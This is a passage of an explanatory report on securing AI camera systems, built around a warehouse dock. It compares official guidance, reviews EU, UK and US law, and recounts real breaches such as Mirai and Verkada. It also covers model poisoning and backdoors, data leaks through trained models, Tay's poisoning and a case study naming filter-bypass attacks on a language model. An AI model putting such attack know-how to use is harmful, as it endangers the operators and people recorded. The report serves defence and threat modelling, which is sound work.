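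The three bodies disagree about how thoroughly to test a retrained model. NSA considers verification and validation necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and wants that data to have the same security as the original training data. ETSI recommends new security tests only for "major" updates, without defining "major". NCSC says a retrained model is a new model, but lets operators decide how often a person should test it by hand, based on their appetite for risk. The dock's monthly model could contain a new backdoor even if 99% of its training data were unchanged, so NSA's rule is the safest. The service can automate most of the tests and reserve manual testing for models whose results have shifted.

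ETSI and NCSC also differ on how much to disclose. ETSI recommends that developers share documentation with operators, including the sources of training data. NCSC warns that publishing details can help attackers. For example, an attacker who learns which open-source model a developer started from can practise on that model. The developer can satisfy both by giving the warehouse the details under a confidentiality agreement and not publishing them.

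The NSA advises that outputs generally be classified at the same level as inputs. That is too lax for the dock, where access should be tighter for a year of arrival times (an output) than for an hour of live pictures of the yard (an input).

### Disposal

NSA follows a six-stage life cycle from NIST that ends with operation and monitoring, with no retirement stage. It covers deletion as part of operation and focuses mainly on the drives. ETSI has a principle for the end of a system's life, but it gives no deletion method, deadline or way to prove deletion. The principle's title includes models, yet the provision on decommissioning mentions only "applicable data and configuration details". Under a neighbouring provision, a developer who transfers or shares ownership of a model is to "securely dispose" of it, which presumably refers to the developer's own remaining copies.

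NCSC states much more clearly that a model is a representation of its training data, and that owners should retire it according to how sensitive that data is. It considers this especially important for models on devices outside controlled environments. When the warehouse replaces its server, wiping the footage would therefore not be enough if the model stayed on the disk.

Deleting everything immediately can be wrong too. NCSC advises owners to consider how long they may need to explain or defend actions based on the system's output, and whether that will require the logs, the model or the training data. If the warehouse dismissed a worker partly because of an alarm, it may need the model that raised the alarm until any dispute over the dismissal is over. Keeping the model in a sealed archive with its own key and an expiry date would be better than leaving the old server in a cupboard.

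### Guidance and law

None of this guidance is law. ETSI's text became a European standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but companies can still choose whether to follow it. The warehouse can make it binding for the dock by putting it in the contract, which is probably the easiest way for a customer to get any of these protections. The main compulsory rules in December 2026 were as follows.

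| Law | Main relevance to the dock | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Footage, face templates, identity logs and perhaps models | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Building face databases by untargeted scraping; inferring workers' emotions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Training data and security of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
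| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of connected hardware and software | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| UK product security law | Passwords and updates for consumer devices | Applies since 29 April 2024 |
| California's connected-device law | Reasonable security features | Applies since 1 January 2020 |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Notice, consent and deletion for face scans | Applies since 2008 |

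### The EU AI Act

Whether the AI Act's strictest rules will cover the dock depends mostly on what the model infers. A detector that only distinguishes people from forklifts is probably not *high-risk*, the Act's term for systems on which it places heavy duties. A system that recognises named workers as they walk past probably is, because the Act lists remote biometric identification. That entry excludes systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as a reader that compares a worker's face with the picture on their badge. Using the log to judge how well people work would bring the system under a separate entry, for employment.

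Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Providers must record where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must also manage labelling and cleaning, check for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. It must also suit the setting in which the system will operate, so a model trained only on daytime footage would be hard to justify for a dock that works at night.

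Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. At the dock, this would apply to false alarms that become training labels. The article doesn't specify how much protection or accuracy is enough, so the technical standards will largely determine that.

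These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. Most private systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Monthly retraining need not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned the changes and included them in its original assessment, which is a good reason to document the retraining process now.

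From December 2027, two further rules will affect how the operator uses and stores names. Nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. A manager therefore couldn't discipline employee 214 for being at the dock at three in the morning based on the log alone. The operator must also normally keep the system's logs for at least six months, and for these systems the logs must include the input that led to each match. For such matches, the operator could no longer delete the names along with the footage after 30 days, but the worker would have a picture to help challenge the entry.

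The bans already apply, including one on building or expanding face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or from camera footage. A model developer that collected every face in its customers' archives to build such a database would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the makers of products such as cameras, sensors and analytics software. Since September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability in their product is being actively exploited, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This duty also covers cameras that were already on sale, including the dock's.

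From December 2027, new products must have secure default settings, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and process only the data they need. Makers must provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally for at least five years. A maker who expects a camera to last ten years can't stop after five, but the warehouse should still check the stated end date before it buys. The Act also requires a way for users to permanently remove all data and settings, which would make retirement much easier, but a camera sold in 2025 may not have one. EU radio-equipment rules have set some security requirements for wireless devices since August 2025.

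### When an inference becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, an ordinary picture of a driver is personal data. It becomes *biometric data* only when software processes it in a way that allows or confirms the driver's identification. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify somebody unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This prohibition covers the 40 face templates, while "Person at door 2" falls under the general rules for personal data.

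Employers can't easily rely on consent because employees may not feel free to refuse. In 2024 the UK's data-protection regulator, applying nearly identical law, ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. They had processed the data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites without offering a clear alternative. The regulator considered ID cards or fobs less intrusive. The warehouse could also use badges, so that it would have no templates to protect.

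The warehouse records the dock for security, so reusing the footage to improve a supplier's product for other customers is a different purpose and needs its own justification. If the cloud service trains a model only for the warehouse and on the warehouse's instructions, it is a *processor*, and the contract must oblige it to delete or return the personal data when the service ends. If it uses the footage for its own products, it will probably have to justify that use itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make some AI training easier to justify, so operators should check the current text before relying on older advice.

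### Is a trained model personal data?

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide case by case. By this test, a recogniser trained on a few hundred workers would probably count as personal data, because Öztürk and Marcel found that such models expose nearly everyone in the training set. A detector with good protection against overfitting is more likely to be anonymous, but the developer needs evidence that it is.

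The board also said that regulators can order a company that developed a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a guide to secure AI systems with personal data, the board wants companies to consider techniques that remove or suppress personal data after training, despite the technical difficulties. The guide also says that companies may keep personal data only as long as necessary, so the 30-day limit on the dock's archive doesn't determine how long its model may be kept.

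### Rules in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general federal law on the security of connected devices. A 2020 law requires federal agencies to buy only devices that meet NIST's guidelines, which doesn't help a private warehouse directly but may improve the products it can choose from. California requires device makers to include reasonable security features. For a device that people can log in to from outside the local network, a unique password or a forced password change at first use counts as reasonable. Either measure would stop an attacker who knows the factory password but would not protect training data.

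Illinois has the best-known American rules on biometrics. A private company needs a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. It must destroy the scan once the scan has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. At $5,000 each, the dock's 40 enrolled workers could claim $200,000.

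UK law bans universal default passwords on consumer devices and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for which they will provide updates. It doesn't cover camera models sold only to businesses, so the warehouse might get less legal protection with a professional camera than with a consumer one. UK data-protection law applies to footage from either camera.

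### The company that had to delete its models

The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever, to delete face-recognition models as well as photos. The commission alleged that Everalbum had promised not to apply face recognition unless users switched it on, but had activated it automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

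Millar and Marshall summarise allegations that, between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum also combined users' pictures with millions of public photos to develop face-recognition services for business customers. According to JOLT Digest, the company sold this technology under the name Ever AI and later Paravision. A person who had uploaded holiday photos could hardly have known that the photos were being used to train a commercial product.

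Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*. It had to delete the pictures from closed accounts and, as Skadden (2021) describes, data from users who didn't give express consent within 90 days. It also had to delete "Affected Work Product". The FTC order's definition of this term, quoted by Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), covers any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. Millar and Marshall summarise this requirement as covering models made without explicit consent, but the quoted definition has no such limit.

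The order was severe because the words "in part" extended it to models trained on users' pictures mixed with millions of others. If the same wording applied to the dock, 500 improperly used frames in a training set of 10,000 would be enough to require deleting the whole model.

Skadden describes the order as a first, as do Haislmaier and Sudentas. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* points to an earlier one, from 2019, in which the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had to delete algorithms derived from Facebook data. Everalbum seems to have been the first such case about machine-learning models. Later, in 2023, the FTC required Ring, which makes home security cameras, to delete models derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, to delete algorithms developed with pictures from its face-recognition system.

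The warehouse could make Everalbum's mistake without intending to deceive anyone. If it posts a notice at the gate promising to delete footage after 30 days, but the cloud service keeps training copies for two years, the promise is false. Private claims can also follow. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that Paravision settled a class action under the Illinois biometric law in February 2021.

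### Making a model revocable

A model is *revocable* if its developer can withdraw it from every device and replace it without stopping the system. To do this, the developer needs records that link each model to its data, a clean model to return to, and a way to disable copies in the field.

Suppose that in December a court forbids any use of the dock's March footage. If each monthly model starts from the previous one's parameters, the March footage has influenced all nine models from April to December, and the developer has to go back to the model released in March. If the developer instead trains each model from the same clean base on the latest three months of footage, the March footage has influenced only the April, May and June models, so the December model can stay in use. This second method makes footage easier to revoke, but it takes more computing and requires the service to keep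 each month's frames for longer, which weakens data minimisation.

A backup of the previous version may work perfectly and still have been trained on the forbidden data. The developer should therefore keep at least one older model trained without any customers' footage, even if it is less accurate.

Protection against rollback can also block the clean model, because a device that refuses old versions will reject it along with an attacker's outdated one. The developer has to sign the clean model again under a higher version number. It can disable the forbidden copies by cancelling their licences or keys, but an offline server won't receive the message, and copies on backup disks have to be deleted separately. Until the dock has a replacement, the door contact and a simple temperature threshold could keep a basic alarm running.

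The same preparation helps after a poisoning attack, so a warehouse that never meets a regulator may still be glad of it.

The final table assumes a warehouse in the EU whose system recognises workers' faces. Controls marked "required" are already mandatory under the GDPR. Those marked "from 2027" will become mandatory in December 2027 under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, for the systems and products those laws cover. Those marked "advised" come from the guidance or from good practice.

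| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Inferences | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Required: record only what the purpose needs | Required: limit how long to keep footage | Required: assess the risks before using face recognition | Advised: plan how to revoke a model |
| Data collection | Required: inform the people recorded. Advised: sign data at the camera | Required: store footage securely | Advised: mark labels that a model produced | Required: have a legal basis. From 2027: document origins, check for errors and bias |
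| Training | – | – | Advised: keep test results confidential | Required: restrict access. From 2027: guard against poisoning. Advised: use signed, read-only versions |
| Distribution | – | – | – | Advised: test what the model reveals before sending it out |
| Operation | From 2027: resist inputs designed to fool the model | Required: control access and delete on time. Advised: sign video | Required: protect identity logs. From 2027: have two people confirm an identification | Advised: isolate any training data on devices |
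| Retraining | Advised: check new footage before using it | Required: justify reusing stored footage | From 2027: keep biased results from feeding back | Required: handle erasure requests. Advised: test every new model |
| Retirement | From 2027: makers provide a way to wipe new devices | Required: delete personal data that nobody needs | Required: delete face templates and old identity logs | Required: the processor deletes or returns footage. Advised: dispose of models as carefully as their data |

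## Which attacks have happened, and do asset-based frameworks help?

Most of the best-documented attacks on camera systems began with a weak password or a badly configured server, and the intruders took control of devices or watched video. None of these attacks involved poisoned footage or clothing patterned to evade detection.

### The Mirai botnet

Mirai was a *botnet*, a large group of hacked devices under an attacker's control. It appeared in August 2016 and spread among cameras, video recorders, routers and printers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) describes how it spread.

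1. An infected device sent connection requests to random internet addresses.
2. When another device answered, the malware tried ten pairs of usernames and passwords from a list of 62, many of them factory settings.
3. If a pair worked, the malware reported it to the attacker's server.
4. A separate program logged in and installed a version of Mirai that suited the new device's processor.
5. The new device searched for others while it waited for orders.

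Suppose a camera used one of the 62 username and password pairs on Mirai's list, and the malware tried ten of them at random on each visit. A single visit would have a 16% chance of success, and 20 visits would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used the devices for more than 15,000 attacks, most of which flooded a target with traffic.

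The owners lost control of their devices, and that control is a foundational asset. Footage was at risk too, but the attackers mainly wanted the internet connections, so most of the people harmed were strangers to the owners. Restarting a camera removed the malware, but the camera could soon be reinfected if its password hadn't been changed.

Mirai infections were also easy to count because the malware's connection requests had a recognisable quirk. Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for these requests. Most attacks on models produce no comparable signal.

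### Verkada's cameras, and how many the intruder saw

In March 2021 an intruder broke into Verkada, a company whose business cameras store video in the cloud. One of its customer-support servers was open to the internet and contained an administrator's credentials. The intruder used them to log in to the website where support staff could view customers' cameras.

The 150,000 cameras often cited for this breach are those the intruder could access. The table compares the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) with Verkada's *Summary* of its investigation.

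| | Complaint | Verkada |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras within reach | Over 150,000 | – |
| Cameras accessed | Thousands | At most 4,530 |
| Longest viewing of one camera | 90 minutes or more | No more than 90 minutes |
| Hashes of customers' passwords | Among the stolen data | No evidence that the intruder reached them |

Verkada's upper limit is about 3% of 150,000 cameras. That limit covers 68 customers, and another 29 had image files on the support server. The two accounts aren't independent, because the complaint relies partly on Verkada's investigation. The case settled before a court could test the differences. Verkada says its logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the intruder watched.

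The Verkada intruder mostly took outputs, including archived video and still images. The intruder also used Verkada's analytics to run 15 searches for people, which produced inferences, and sent commands to 25 cameras. Some customers' Wi-Fi credentials and door-badge data, which are foundational assets, may also have leaked.

Verkada learned of the March 2021 breach only when a media outlet asked about it. Cloudflare, an affected customer, reports in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* that the first unauthorised access came 27 hours before a reporter contacted Cloudflare. Three months earlier, another attacker had installed Mirai on a Verkada server used to build firmware. According to the complaint, Verkada didn't notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon's cloud-security staff flagged the activity.

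Verkada later agreed to pay $2.95 million, but according to the FTC, this penalty was for unlawful marketing emails. For the security failures, the company had to set up a security programme. The court issued the agreed order, according to the US Department of Justice's *$2.95M Penalty and Permanent Injunction Resolves Lawsuit Against Verkada Inc*. Verkada must test its systems every year and certify its compliance annually for 20 years, according to the National Law Review.

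### Camera breaches in 2025 and 2026

Attackers were still exploiting weak passwords nine years after Mirai. South Korean police arrested four people over the hacking of 120,000 home cameras, according to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025). TechCentral.ie (2025) reports that one suspect hacked 63,000 cameras and another about 70,000. These figures add up to more than 120,000, so the two may have hacked some of the same cameras.

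Some live feeds from Flock Safety, which supplies cameras to American police forces, were open to anyone on the internet in late 2025. Outsiders could also control the cameras, according to WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*. Flock called the exposure an isolated configuration issue that affected only a few cameras. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes reporters who watched a camera follow a man on rollerblades until he appeared on another exposed feed. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) classifies this as an AI incident, although the fault was in the settings, not in a model. Counts of "AI incidents" can therefore include ordinary security failures.

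In September 2026, hackers examined a stolen Flock camera. According to SimeonOnSecurity, a transparency group published complete copies of a Flock camera's file system that month. The copies apparently came from the same device, and such copies would normally include any model stored on the camera. An expert cited in *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026) saw no sign that the hackers had also compromised Flock's wider cloud network.

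A firewall doesn't necessarily protect a camera that its owner can reach through the maker's cloud service. *Dahua Cameras Hijacked Through Cloud Access, Even Behind Firewalls* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that attackers took over Dahua cameras this way. If the dock's cameras have such a service, the warehouse should turn it off unless somebody needs it. Attackers may also want the camera system only as a route to something else, such as the company's network in the attacks that Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers are breaking into company networks via hacked CCTV camera software*.

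The Dutch intelligence service AIVD (2026) and its military counterpart warned in July that Russian state actors were systematically spying through internet-connected cameras. According to The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks*, the attackers exploit default passwords and outdated firmware, then run image-recognition software on the video to find military vehicles and their cargo. The Dutch services say Russia has used some hacked cameras in Ukraine to locate soldiers and support attempts to kill them. *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, 2026), published by the French data-protection regulator, also describes military surveillance through hacked cameras.

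This weakens the IMSS framework's case for ranking inferences above raw video. Anyone who steals the video can produce the inferences with a suitable model, so the rival firm no longer needs weeks to work out delivery times from the dock's footage.

| Incident | Way in | Main asset lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | Factory passwords | Foundational: control of the devices |
| Verkada, 2021 | Exposed server with stored credentials | Outputs: video and images |
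| South Korean home cameras, 2025 | Guessable passwords | Outputs: private footage |
| Flock feeds, 2025 | Configuration error | Outputs: live video; also control of the cameras |
| Flock camera, 2026 | Physical possession of a camera | Foundational: the camera's software; perhaps also the model |
| Russian espionage, reported 2026 | Default passwords and outdated firmware | Outputs: video of military routes |
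| Dahua cameras, 2026 | Cloud access | Foundational: control of the cameras |

### Confirmed attacks on the models themselves

Publicly confirmed attacks on the models in deployed sensor systems are rare. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes two criminal cases that come close. In China, two people turned photographs into videos and fed them to a tax authority's face-recognition check through modified phones. They collected about $77 million through false invoices from 2018 onwards. In California, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in 2020 and 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He forged driving licences with pictures of himself in wigs, so the face-recognition software correctly matched his face to the licence photos.

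In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was an attack on availability through the sensors, and it needed no knowledge of machine learning. None of these attackers used a computed pattern like the ones that fool detectors in laboratory tests.

The usual real-world example of poisoning is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to produce abusive messages within a day in 2016. But Tay had no sensors, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning the training data of a deployed camera or multi-sensor system.

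### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners cover machine learning in general, and the main ones are several years old. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to be targeted. This pattern leaves an organisation poorly protected against a first attack, or against one it never noticed.

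*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024) combined published reports with newly collected ones and found only 32 security incidents. Many resulted from not following ordinary good practice in security and privacy, which fits the camera breaches. None of these samples is large or specific enough to show how often attackers target the models in multi-sensor systems.

### Why an attack might go unnoticed

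Operators can report only the attacks they detect, and a successful attack on a model can look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose 4,000 people cross a warehouse dock in a month and the detector misses 5% of them, or 200. A backdoor that hid one burglar would raise the number of misses to 201. Even if the owner discovered the theft, they would probably blame the missed detection on rain or a bad camera angle, and few owners would pay to investigate the training data.

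Leaks through a model can be even harder to detect than the break-in at Verkada, which failed to notice intruders logging in to its servers. Somebody who copies the model file can test it for drivers' pictures on their own computer, and the warehouse's logs won't record those tests.

If each poisoning attack had a 2% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of 50 attacks became public. The absence of public cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened, though this calculation doesn't show that any have.

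Attacks on models probably also really are uncommon, because attackers usually have easier options. A burglar who can log in with a factory password gains little from designing a jacket to fool the model. The warehouse should therefore fix its passwords and exposed servers first, though attackers could turn to the model once those routes are closed. Cloud services could improve the evidence by relabelling random samples of old training sets and publishing how many false labels they find.

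### Starting from attacks or from assets

Analysts disagree about where to start looking for such threats. In an attack-first analysis, they take a known attack, for example from ATLAS, and check whether somebody could carry out each step against the product. In an asset-first analysis, they start with the product's own weaknesses.

Analysts who start with a catalogue of attacks can learn about dangers they would never have thought of. Few people who install cameras would guess that an umbrella against a fence could corrupt next month's model. ATLAS also lists the steps of an attack in order, which shows several places to stop it, and its case studies help a small operator decide what to check first. Organisations that use the same names for techniques can compare incidents more easily.

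Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the case for starting with assets. Their method has four main steps.

1. For each stage of the system's life, analysts list the assets present and what each known weakness would let an attacker do to them.
2. For components from outside, they write down what an attacker might already have done to them, and justify any trust. A widely studied model from a large company deserves more trust than one from an anonymous account.
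3. Analysts break each known attack down into the minimum capabilities it requires. A backdoor attack requires the ability to add training data and to make limited changes to an input.
4. Software compares the two lists and reports every attack whose requirements are met.

A passer-by at the dock has both of the capabilities that a backdoor attack requires, so the software would report that attack.

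The main advantage is that the first two steps stay valid when somebody discovers a new attack. Suppose the dock has 30 known weaknesses and researchers publish ten new attacks with two requirements each. An attack-first analyst might have to check 300 combinations of attack and weakness, while an asset-first analyst would look up 20 requirements in an existing list. A hardware specialist can also record that a fault can change the model's parameters, without having to know which attacks this makes possible.

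However, the third step of the asset-first method needs a catalogue of attacks, so the method can't identify an attack that nobody has described. Whoever maintains the catalogue also takes on much of the work, and one mistake in the catalogue could affect every product that relies on it.

The published procedure could also raise false alarms, because it checks whether some entry in the list satisfies each requirement, but not whether one attacker could have all the capabilities. If only a cloud engineer can alter the labels and only a burglar can reach the camera, the procedure could combine them into one attacker. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell analysts to consider different attackers separately, but their pseudocode doesn't enforce this.

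Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say that the two approaches complement each other and that defenders will benefit most from using both. Bitton, Maman and colleagues had already combined them in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021). They list 15 assets, 11 kinds of access an attacker might have, and the attacks that each makes possible. They also extended MulVAL, a program that works out how an intruder could move through a network one weakness at a time. An ordinary analysis treats a training file like any other file on a server, but their version can trace how a changed file affects the model's decisions, which may happen on a different machine. At the dock, it could trace a path from a stolen password at the cloud service to a missed burglar.

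### What Intel's case study shows

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested their method on a system in which a language model answers questions using a company's documents. They identified three possible attacks: bypassing the login checks, extracting data from the document database, and wording a request to get past the filter protecting the language model. They considered the database well protected and concluded that the filter needed the most attention.

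This example is a useful illustration but a weak test of the method. The researchers designed the method themselves and didn't compare it with any other on the same system. They don't say how many threats they found, how many they missed or how long the analysis took. An experienced analyst would probably have suspected the filter without the method, because bypassing such filters is one of the best-known attacks on language models.

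The case study also departs from the method. It lists the ability to bypass the filter as a requirement for getting past the filter, which is circular. The table of threats includes "execute", which isn't one of the nine capabilities the researchers define. The system also has no cameras or other physical sensors, so the study can't show how well the method handles a passer-by.

In a second example, the researchers analyse a programming assistant that might download a malicious software package with the same name as a private one. They trace the attack clearly across several assets and argue that conventional analysis would look mainly at the environment where the code runs. Software engineers already knew about this attack, though, so the example doesn't show that the method finds threats other methods miss.

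### Does threat modelling work?

Experiments on older methods suggest that threat modelling finds real problems but misses many. In *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015) had 57 master's students use STRIDE. The students reported relatively few incorrect threats but overlooked many real ones. The Software Engineering Institute's *Evaluation of Threat Modeling Methodologies* (2016) compared STRIDE with using a set of prompt cards and with imagining particular attackers. The cards helped people find more types of threat but also led to more false ones, while imagining attackers produced few false threats but covered fewer types.

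Neither study tested ATLAS or Intel's method. No published controlled comparison of attack-first and asset-first analysis seems to exist for multi-sensor systems, so any claim that one finds more threats than the other is still a guess.

A convincing study would give teams several realistic systems like the dock's, each with weaknesses that independent experts had planted and checked. The researchers would randomly assign the teams to ATLAS, the asset-first method or no particular method, with equal training and time. Graders who didn't know which method a team had used would count the threats it found, missed and wrongly reported. The teams would then have a short time to update their results for five newly described attacks, which would test reuse, the main advantage claimed for the asset-first method.

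The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose each system had 40 known threats, teams' scores had a standard deviation of six, and a difference of four threats mattered. About 36 teams per method, or 108 across the three methods, would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level.

The researchers should also return a year later to see which weaknesses the owners have fixed. According to the US Department of Justice, two outside firms had warned Verkada about security gaps, including weak account controls and poor logging, before the March 2021 breach. The second firm delivered its findings only the month before.
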